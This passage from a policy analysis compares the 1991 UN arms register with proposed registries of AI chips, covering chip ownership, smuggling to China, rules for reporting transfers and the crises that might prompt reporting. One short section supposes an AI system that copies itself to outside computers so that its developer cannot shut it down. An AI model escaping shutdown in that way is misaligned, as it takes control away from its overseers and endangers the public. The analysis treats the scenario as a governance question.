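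Governments' support for transparency varied, and it seems to have been strongest when most of the burden would fall on others. Belgium, Germany, Japan and Spain had sponsored the Register, but they resisted American efforts to strengthen the nuclear protocol, as did Canada. All five had large civil nuclear industries, and they objected that the new rules would not apply to the United States, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States had been lukewarm about the Register but led the effort to agree on the protocol.

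The five countries' complaint was similar to the importers' objection to the Register. President Clinton broke the deadlock over the protocol by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as its treaty status allowed. This was a bigger concession than the Register's sponsors had made.

The stronger inspections had other causes besides the war. The IAEA also mentions its difficulty in verifying North Korea's first declaration, and South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons and join the treaty. Both kept attention on the subject after Iraq had faded from the news. The protocol took almost six years from the discoveries in Iraq, so these events had time to influence it.

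### An earlier war without a register

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. In less than three weeks the two sides lost well over 2,000 tanks, and the Soviet Union and the United States flew in weapons while the fighting continued. The world's arms trade rose from roughly $20 billion a year in the early 1970s to more than $35 billion in 1973, at 1988 prices, according to US government figures that the United Nations experts cite. East Asia was probably still the largest importing region that year, so the October war can explain only part of the increase. The Middle East became the largest importing region in 1974 and remained so.

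The war showed what imported weapons could do at least as vividly as the invasion of Kuwait did, but no register followed. Three years later, the First Committee would not even vote on a proposal for a study.

Much else was different in 1973. The superpowers were arming opposite sides, and no UN group was working on a plan to publicise the arms trade. Arab oil producers cut supplies to countries that supported Israel, so Western governments were soon preoccupied with energy. Higher oil prices then gave several Middle Eastern governments more money to buy weapons and industrial countries a strong reason to sell them.

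The suppliers also had less cause for regret in 1973, because their customers used the weapons more or less as expected. In 1990 Iraq, which had bought arms from both France and the Soviet Union, seized Kuwait, an oil-rich neighbour friendly to the West. French troops then joined a coalition against an army that France had helped to equip.

Iraq had attacked Western forces with imported weapons once before. In May 1987 one of its aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with French-made missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US government accepted Iraq's explanation that the attack was a mistake. Iraq was then fighting Iran, and few Western governments wanted Iraq to lose.

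A war fought with imported weapons is therefore not enough to produce a register. The 1973 case cannot show which missing condition mattered most, because all were missing at once.

### When does a shock lead to reporting?

The Cold War thaw and the experts' work had probably made some modest measure likely in the early 1990s, but the war led the Assembly to create a register by the end of 1991. Without the invasion, the Assembly might well have settled for the model reporting methods that Plaja had suggested, or for another study.

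Some of the conditions that seem to have mattered also have support from outside the Register's own history:

- **A proposal is ready, or nearly so, when the shock comes.** Nobody had one in 1973, and supporters of limits on arms sales had none in 1991. The IAEA's draft sped up the nuclear negotiation, although its staff wrote it after the shock. Kingdon's research on American policy points the same way.
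- **The great powers are not arming opposite sides.** They were in 1973, and the Soviet Union and the United States were still on opposite sides in the vote of 1976.
- **Countries that expect to bear most of the burden win a concession.** Complaints about unequal treatment helped to defeat the drafts of 1925 and 1976. Concessions eased the way for both the Register and the nuclear protocol.

The evidence for these other conditions comes from the Register alone:

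- **The shock embarrasses the suppliers.** The contrast with 1973 fits this, but too much else was different to count it as a second case.
- **A large exporter proposes the measure at some cost to itself.** Britain did, and had to change its own law.
- **Governments are discussing something stricter, so that reporting looks mild.** This has the weakest support, because the British proposal came first.
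- **The first request is small.** The Assembly asked only for simple counts, and reporting was voluntary.

Whether a shock leads to voluntary reports or to inspections seems to depend mainly on whether a state has broken an existing binding promise. The only evidence for this is two outcomes of the same war.

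## How well would a record of transfers capture the accumulation of AI chips?

Governments designed the Register for tanks, warships and aircraft. In the past few years, researchers and legislators have proposed similar records of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. A company with more chips can train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers, so the number of chips it can use is a rough guide to what it can do with AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogues more than 500 large systems from public data, found that the computing power used to train the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. That growth relied mainly on larger AI supercomputers, the biggest of which had more than 100,000 chips.

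### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

Very few companies can supply AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google and Amazon design much of the rest. These designers own no chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Its factories depend on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, according to Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026). China's Huawei designs its own chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

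Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

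The companies that train the best-known models often own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented from cloud companies.

From customs records and figures on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including what China made itself. The five companies' share is almost the same as the American one, but this is a coincidence, since their share includes their chips in any country and the American share includes all chips on American soil, whoever owns them.

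### Who can see the accumulation now

The companies know the most. TSMC knows how many chips it has made, Nvidia knows who ordered them, and a cloud company knows where its chips are and which customers are using them. They publish little of this information. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI has to rely on analysts' estimates to divide that half among them.

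Export-control offices know about the sales they license. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but its officials do not license domestic sales, and they cannot tell from a licence where a chip is a year later. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025).

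Customs officers record every declared shipment, but according to the website World Trade Atlas, their product codes do not separate AI chips from ordinary processors and personal computers. The League of Nations had a similar problem when it tried to identify weapons in foreign trade statistics.

That leaves outside estimators, and Epoch AI now does for chips roughly what SIPRI did for weapons before 1991. Companies do not disclose most of their chip sales, so Epoch AI estimates many of them by dividing a seller's revenue by a likely price per chip. These estimates can be checked against a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Its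 total was about 2 per cent too low, and its Blackwell figure was about 15 per cent too low. Adding up Iraq's imported tanks gave a much worse estimate of its tank force.

Governments rely on these estimates too. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, used Epoch AI's data to chart AI computing power. It treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of its chart of planned systems because there was too little information. In the 1980s, by contrast, the US government published its own estimates of the arms trade.

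The estimates are least certain where someone has a reason to withhold information. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among the laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

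### How chips differ from weapons

A defence ministry can count its own tanks, but AI chips mostly belong to private companies, so a government would first need the legal power to make those companies report. Britain needed a new law in 1991 even to disclose arms sales that it had licensed itself.

Private ownership need not rule out a register. The United Nations experts of 1991 counted sales between private companies in different states as one of four types of arms transfer. But most of the secrets in a chip register would be commercial. Google's competitors could learn a good deal about its plans from a yearly figure for its purchases.

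A harder problem is that AI chips have both civilian and military uses. The experts, who had decided against classifying goods by buyer, called dual-use equipment a "contentious problem" and went no further. They could leave it unresolved because a tank is a weapon whoever owns it, and only borderline items on the list were in doubt.

Any AI chip could have civilian or military uses. The same chip can recommend videos in the morning and analyse satellite photographs for an air force in the afternoon, without moving or changing hands. A register could not sort chips by user, so it would have to define them by their technical properties and count the civilian ones too. The totals would measure a country's capacity for AI in general, and readers could learn little from them about its armed forces. In 1991 the UN General Assembly referred the issue of transfers of "high technology with military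 applications" to the Conference on Disarmament, so the Register has no method for handling such technology that a chip register could copy.

AI chips are easier to spot when many are in one place. A tank is hard to mistake for anything else, but a server full of AI chips looks like any other server and fits in a van. A system of 100,000 chips, however, can use as much electricity as a medium-sized city, and it needs buildings and power lines that satellites can photograph. Outsiders can find the biggest sites, but they have to estimate what is inside. Epoch AI's list of large data centres still covers a minority of the world's AI chips, according to its *AI Chip Owners*.

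Chips also age much faster than weapons. An army may keep a tank for thirty years or more, but an AI chip probably lasts three to six, and newer models overtake it even sooner. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Rapid growth in sales largely removes one weakness of a record of transfers, the need to know the starting stock. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the last two years' chips make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84 per cent, of all the computing power ever sold. A record that began two years ago would therefore miss only about a sixth of the total.

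But the same growth makes delay a much bigger problem. Under the Register's original timetable, returns for each calendar year were due on 30 April of the next. If the world's stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 36 per cent larger by that date than at the end of the year the returns covered, and more than three times as large by the time the next returns were due.

Even a short lag between sale and use can put the number of chips sold well above the number running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation.

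The small number of producers should make reporting easier, since one manufacturer's records would cover nearly the whole supply. But that manufacturer is in Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations and could not file a return. Taiwan's status has already caused trouble for the Register. China stayed out for about ten years from the late 1990s in protest at American entries for weapons sold to Taiwan. A UN register of chips would therefore have to depend on reports from importers, above all the United States.

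### One order of chips, four states

Suppose a company in state A designs a chip and orders 100,000 of them from a factory in state B. The factory ships them directly to the company's data centre in state C, and the company rents them to users in state D.

The 1991 annex asked governments to report what entered or left their territory. The 1992 panel added that title and control must pass to the other state. To apply the panel's rule to private companies, assume that a company counts as part of the state where it has its headquarters. The two rules then give these results:

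| State | Its part in the deal | Reported under a territory rule | Reported under a title-and-control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its company designs and owns the chips | Nothing | 100,000 imported from B |
| B | Its factory makes them | 100,000 exported to C | 100,000 exported to A |
| C | It houses them | 100,000 imported from B | Nothing |
| D | Its residents use them | Nothing | Nothing |

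Under the territory rule, C appears to have acquired 100,000 chips that belong to someone else. Under the title-and-control rule, C reports nothing, for the same reason that Saudi Arabia did not have to report American tanks sent there for American troops. Under that rule, A reports importing chips that never entered A.

Neither rule records the users in D, although they may be getting most of the benefit. They could train a large model on all 100,000 chips while their government truthfully filed a nil return. Using chips in another country is ordinary business. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), models the trade in computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between them, because the hardware costs about the same everywhere. A company therefore has no strong cost reason to put its chips where its customers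 are. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips that stay outside China, with some restrictions.

The word "control" also applies poorly to chips. An army that buys a tank owns it, keeps it and decides how to use it. In the example, the users in D decide what the chips compute, the company in A can cut off their access, and the government of C can seize the chips or switch off the power. Owner and user can differ even within one country. Epoch AI, for instance, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

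If a company based in C bought the chips instead, both rules would show an import by C. The rules give different results only when the owner and the site are in different countries, which is fairly common for the big American cloud companies. National totals could then vary considerably depending on the rule. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found this in the wider AI supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland held nine positions, but activity on Swiss territory accounted for only one. Vietnam's companies held one position, while its territory hosted four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity.

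The name on the invoice also does not always identify the real owner. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS describes a complex ownership structure behind the company that may have ties to China. Joint ventures make ownership unclear for more innocent reasons, because a technology company may share ownership of its data centre with a developer and outside investors.

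A territory rule could also lead to double counting, because many chips are shipped across borders twice. If the factory in B had sent the 100,000 chips to a fifth state for assembly into servers, that state would have reported importing and then exporting them, and the world's reported imports would have added up to 200,000. The Register's form asks for the country of origin when it is not the exporter, which would help a reader identify the second shipment if the assembler knew and reported how many chips were in each server.

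### Would the largest holder appear?

A country with its own tank factory could arm without reporting anything. But a register of AI chip transfers would show the United States, the largest holder of the chips, as by far the biggest importer, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (Thailand Business News, November 2026) reported that AI hardware had made Taiwan a larger supplier of goods to the United States than mainland China.

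Google designs its own chips, known as TPUs, but buys them from another American company, Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC. The sale from Broadcom to Google is domestic, while the delivery from Taiwan is an import under either rule if the chips go to an American data centre. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Most of the chips still come from Taiwan, so for now the United States, the strongest country, would disclose the most, which is the reverse of the importers' old complaint. It would disclose less if more of the manufacturing moved there. TSMC has begun to make Nvidia chips in Arizona, and any that it also packages and sells in the country would be missing from the record because they would never cross a border.

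China would escape much more easily, because a register of transfers would omit the chips that Huawei makes and sells at home. By April 2026 Chinese buyers were getting more computing power from Huawei's chips than from Nvidia's, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, runs on the company's own chips. It has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, so the omission would hardly change the global total, but it would badly distort the figure for China. Smuggling would distort that figure further, since smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would also be missing.

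Comparing two countries' trade figures can uncover some of the smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, since customs statistics often disagree for ordinary reasons and these figures include servers without AI chips. But the Register's founders hoped for this kind of comparison, and it worked here because Chinese customs officers had no reason to hide goods that only American law prohibited. China might have a reason to hide AI chips if it had to report them to other governments.

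### Counting from the factory

Most proposals for chip registries avoid the Register's main weakness by tracking chips from the factory instead of from the border. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues suggested an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Each chip could carry a unique identifier. The record of transfers would show how much computing power each country and company possessed at any time.

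A record of transfers could work better for chips than for tanks, because few factories make chips and those that predate the registry would soon matter little. The registry would also count domestic sales, so American and Chinese companies could not avoid it by buying at home, as long as their suppliers reported. Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledged that a registry might create a black market in unregistered chips. The registry would also need some record of the chips that owners scrap, or its totals would include chips that no longer exist.

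The Chip Security Act, a narrower proposal introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. As introduced, it would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where exported chips are and who is using them. This would be a register of stocks, but it would cover only American companies' chips in other countries, because its purpose is to catch smugglers. It would leave out chips in the United States, where most of them are, so foreign governments could object to it much as importers objected to the Register in 1991.

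Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, made the most far-reaching proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft treaty, states would find the AI chips they already have and move all but small groups of them to declared sites, where inspectors could monitor their use. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factories. The draft starts with existing chips because they could be used to train a forbidden model, and a record of future sales would not include them.

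In the four-state example, a factory-based registry could list all 100,000 chips as owned in A and located in C. It would still omit the users in D unless the cloud company reported its customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained certain large AI models.

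## Could a shock like the Gulf War lead states to report AI chips?

In 1991 the Gulf War helped turn a register of arms transfers from one option in an experts' report into a General Assembly resolution within months. A crisis could conceivably do the same for one of the chip registries researchers have proposed. A comparable crisis would be a public harm that many governments trace to an accumulation of AI chips that suppliers had helped build up.

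A buildup of chips is not enough to make states report them. Iraq's tanks caused little alarm until Iraq invaded Kuwait. If governments trace a harm to something other than chips, they will regulate that instead. And if exporters did not help create the problem, they will not feel the embarrassment that Britain felt in 1991.

No such crisis had happened by early December 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which discussed American and Chinese plans for an incident line that September, still treated one as something to prepare for. It could begin with the discovery of a hidden build-up, a destructive attack that AI made possible, or a developer losing control of its system.

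### A hidden build-up of chips

The first of these would be most like Iraq's case. If governments discovered that a country had secretly gathered far more AI chips than anyone thought and was using them militarily, they would blame the chips directly. They could also easily name the suppliers, because there are so few.

A smaller version has already come to light. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, diverted advanced chips to China. Both companies deny wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia had long denied this, according to NPR's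 *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some still-boxed servers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

The leaders of the Senate Banking Committee wanted to stop the flow of chips to China rather than record it. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that any door through which advanced chips reach China "must be slammed shut". Scott also objected to reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

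A register might help catch smugglers, as the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures suggests. But few governments outside the United States have reason to think the smuggling harms them. It breaks American export law but no international rule. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, by contrast, broke the UN Charter, and almost every government condemned it.

Smuggling also allows suppliers to present themselves as victims. The countries that armed Iraq had mostly done so legally and openly, which was more embarrassing than being deceived by smugglers. The nearest equivalent would be harm done with chips that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell. The Trump administration has permitted sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer the company's newest chip. If Chinese forces used H200s in an attack on Taiwan, the US government would be in much the same position as France was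 when its troops faced an Iraqi army it had helped arm.

A war over Taiwan would fit the definition of a comparable shock, but it would probably make a register harder to agree on. Iraq was a middling power that all five permanent members of the Security Council were willing to condemn. A Taiwan war would divide the United States and China, whose reports would matter most, as the October war divided Washington and Moscow in 1973. Governments could agree more easily about a chip build-up in a third country, but few chips have gone to countries other than those two.

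### An attack that AI made possible

If criminals or a hostile state used AI to shut down hospitals and power grids in several countries, nobody could dispute the harm, but investigators would probably trace it to an AI model and to badly protected software. The attackers would not need to own many chips. They could pay for access to a model, steal one, or download a published one. A single server with eight AI chips can run many of the large published models, and those eight would make up 0.016 per cent of the total in a country that reported 50,000 chips.

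The model's developer would get most of the blame. Chip makers could answer, with some justification, that they had sold a general-purpose machine.

Governments reacted in roughly this way to NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. The United States, Britain and several allies blamed Russian military intelligence, and the American government imposed sanctions and later charged individual officers. A proposal that states report how many computers they owned would have looked absurd.

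Chips would matter more if the attacker had run an enormous number of AI agents at once, because that would take a large data centre, and people would ask who had equipped it. Even then, investigators would mainly want to know what the data centre had been doing that week, which a yearly count of chips cannot show.

American officials already seem to see AI-directed cyberattacks as something to share warnings about. Before the presidents of the United States and China met in Washington in September 2026, the American side planned to raise these attacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report cited in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

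### A system that its developer cannot control

AI chips would get more attention if an AI system copied itself to outside computers and its developer could not shut it down. Building an advanced system takes a large cluster of chips, and any escaped copy needs chips to run on. Governments searching for copies would want to know where all the large clusters were, but most have no list of them.

They would need that list within hours, though, so a return giving national totals for the previous year would be useless during the emergency. It could help afterwards, as a first step towards limiting how much computing power one developer may have. But governments frightened enough to want limits might skip the voluntary count and demand inspections at once, as in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

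It is also unclear whose chip sales would be to blame, because the AI developer would probably be an American company using chips in American data centres. Foreign governments would blame the company and the officials who had failed to supervise it, and would ask for an earlier warning next time.

Governments agreed to new reporting rules after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Five months later, at the International Atomic Energy Agency, governments adopted a convention that obliged its members to notify other states of nuclear accidents likely to affect them. This was much quicker than the sixteen months between the invasion of Kuwait and the vote on the Register, and the duty was legally binding. But the convention only required states to report accidents, and they did not have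 to report what reactors they had. In 1994 governments adopted a second treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires members to report regularly on how they keep their nuclear power plants safe. An accident can therefore lead states to report on what they have, but in this case it took eight years and the reports were about safety.

### What governments did in 2026

The smuggling affair has so far led to national investigations. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for commerce secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Senators also threatened to summon Nvidia's board.

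The other main American measure grew out of worry about the models themselves rather than any single disaster. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

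The accord covers how companies control their models, not how many chips they own. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. An accord on chips with the same members would leave out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

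Governments made only one agreement in 2026 to report anything to each other, and it covers AI incidents. In September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

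Bessent told reporters that moving from opacity to "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. Diplomats had also used the word "transparency" in 1991. But the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. The channel is also still mostly a promise, as by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

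The United Nations has not yet asked governments for data. In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia wrote the draft, which may explain some of the opposition. The draft supports a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a Russian legal news report. It won the votes of fewer than half the UN's members even though it would not require governments to provide any figures, so a resolution requiring their chip totals would probably struggle.

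The UN General Assembly can still pass resolutions on AI by large majorities when the subject is clearly military. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports one such vote. AI chips are an awkward subject for the Assembly because they are neither clearly weapons nor clearly civilian goods.

### The conditions of 1991 in December 2026

The Register's founding suggests seven conditions that help a shock lead states to report. A few hold for AI chips today, but the more important ones mostly do not.

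Researchers have described chip registries in some detail, but no group of government experts has turned one into a text that diplomats could vote on. Arms registers were at the same stage before 1988. The expert group that studied them took from December 1988 to July 1991. If the Assembly ordered a similar study in December 2027 and the experts worked at the same pace, they would finish in July 2030. The new scientific panel might work faster, but the draft that supports it deals with non-military uses of AI, and a count of chips would cover military uses as well.

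Relations between the great powers are harder to judge. Trump and Xi exchanged state visits in May and September 2026, and their governments at least talk about AI. After the first visit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from a conservative American think tank, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged. On chips, the sceptics have the better evidence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists eight results of the September visit, one of which concerns AI, but does not mention chips.

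The rivalry is also about the goods that a register would count. In 1991 the Soviet Union made its own tanks, so other states could not have deprived its army of them by refusing to sell. China still wants foreign chips, and the United States is trying to control which ones it gets. If China reported its chips, American officials could see how well their controls were working, so China would be foolish to report them without getting something in return.

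This makes a concession to China essential, and the obvious one is to loosen export controls, which according to Stanciuc is the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Washington could license more sales on condition that buyers report where the chips are and who uses them. Nvidia would gain customers, and buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf could show that their chips had not been diverted. After the hearing of 3 December, however, an administration that offered China more chips in return for a yearly report would infuriate senators from both parties.

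The shock of 2026 has mainly embarrassed one company before its own country's legislature, whereas in 1991 several governments had to explain their own sales. No large chip exporter has proposed a register that would place a burden on itself. The American proposal for incident warnings would place little burden on the United States. Taiwan, which would have the best figures, cannot put forward a resolution at the UN. Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, which all supply parts or machinery that the chip industry depends on, could do so, but none of them could make the scheme work without American data.

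Stricter measures are being discussed more seriously than in 1991. Chip companies that face a ban on advanced AI or a closed Chinese market have good reason to favor a yearly count of chips. However, this condition had the weakest support in the Register's own history. The AI companies have also found a mild alternative in the White House accord, which does not require them to disclose their chips.

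A simple first request would be for each government to report one number a year, the total computing power of the AI chips on its territory. This would be less work than filling in the Register's form, but most governments would need new laws to obtain the number from the companies that own the chips.

### Would a crisis lead to reporting or to something harsher?

One reason to expect a register of AI chips is that it could serve both buyers and sellers. Edward Laurance thought that buyers and sellers of conventional arms accepted the UN Register because they feared stricter controls, and his argument may apply better to chips than it did to tanks. Nvidia loses sales whenever the United States tightens its export rules. Those rules have changed several times since 2022, so countries that import chips cannot be sure of their next delivery. Regular reports would be an easy way for both sides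 to keep the trade going after a scandal.

A register that followed AI chips from the factory would also give governments information they lack. The exporters who armed Iraq knew what they had sold and where it was, but Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, may not know where its products end up. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are", according to NPR. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud companies.

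Companies that have let outside auditors examine their safety controls might be less alarmed at letting the same auditors certify how many chips they have. Governments could then publish national totals without revealing any one company's count, at least in countries where several companies own large numbers of chips.

The case against begins in 2026, when the first scandal about chips led to a demand to deny them to rivals. That was a sensible reaction for anyone who believes, as Huang told the committee, that America must win a global competition in AI. A government in such a competition wants to know how many chips its rival has but has little wish to publish its own total. A shock that made chips look more dangerous would also make them look more valuable, and governments might then treat the location and size of data centres as military secrets.

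States can restrict exports and set up a reporting system at the same time. The Security Council kept its arms embargo on Iraq while the Register began work, and the United States controlled exports of advanced technology throughout. But the embargo applied to one small country with few defenders, whereas chip controls are aimed mainly at China. A register without China would omit the world's second-largest holder of AI chips.

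Taiwan's status is another reason for doubt. China has boycotted the Register over a few American entries for Taiwan, and Taiwan would be the source of most entries in a register of chip transfers. Governments could avoid the problem by counting installed chips without asking where they came from, but they could then no longer check an exporter's figures against an importer's.

The third possibility is that states agree to inspections. Governments strengthened nuclear inspections after 1991 largely because Iraq had broken a binding promise. No state has made a binding promise about AI chips, but governments might be frightened into making one if they lost control of an AI system and it killed many people. They would then have reason to send inspectors, because a single large hidden cluster could defeat the purpose of the agreement. States might still file yearly returns, which inspectors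 would check as they check states' declarations under nuclear safeguards.

Present evidence suggests that states would most likely tighten export controls after another smuggling scandal and improve incident warnings after an attack or an accident. If a crisis does lead to a chip register, it will probably start among the United States and a few friendly suppliers and buyers, including Taiwan, rather than at the UN. Such a group could begin without China, but its register would then reveal little about China's accumulation of chips, which worries its members most.

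Several events would make a wider register more likely. A government could ask the General Assembly for an expert study of AI computing power, as Colombia and Italy did for arms transfers in 1988. American and Chinese officials could put data centres or chip numbers on the agenda of their dialogue, though Washington has so far kept chip controls out of it. American export licences could require buyers to report to their own governments as well as to Washington. A large holder publishing its own total before anyone else had agreed to would be the most telling event, because it would be giving something up.

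Other events would support the pessimists' view. The administration could withdraw permission to sell the H200, or Congress could bar Chinese customers from renting chips abroad. Lutnick's appearance on 17 December may give an early hint of either. Governments could classify data centre figures that companies now publish. Washington and Beijing might also handle a serious incident through their new channel without either asking how many chips the other had. Binding inspection would become more plausible if states first accepted a limit on training or on chips, since inspectors would then have a promise to check.
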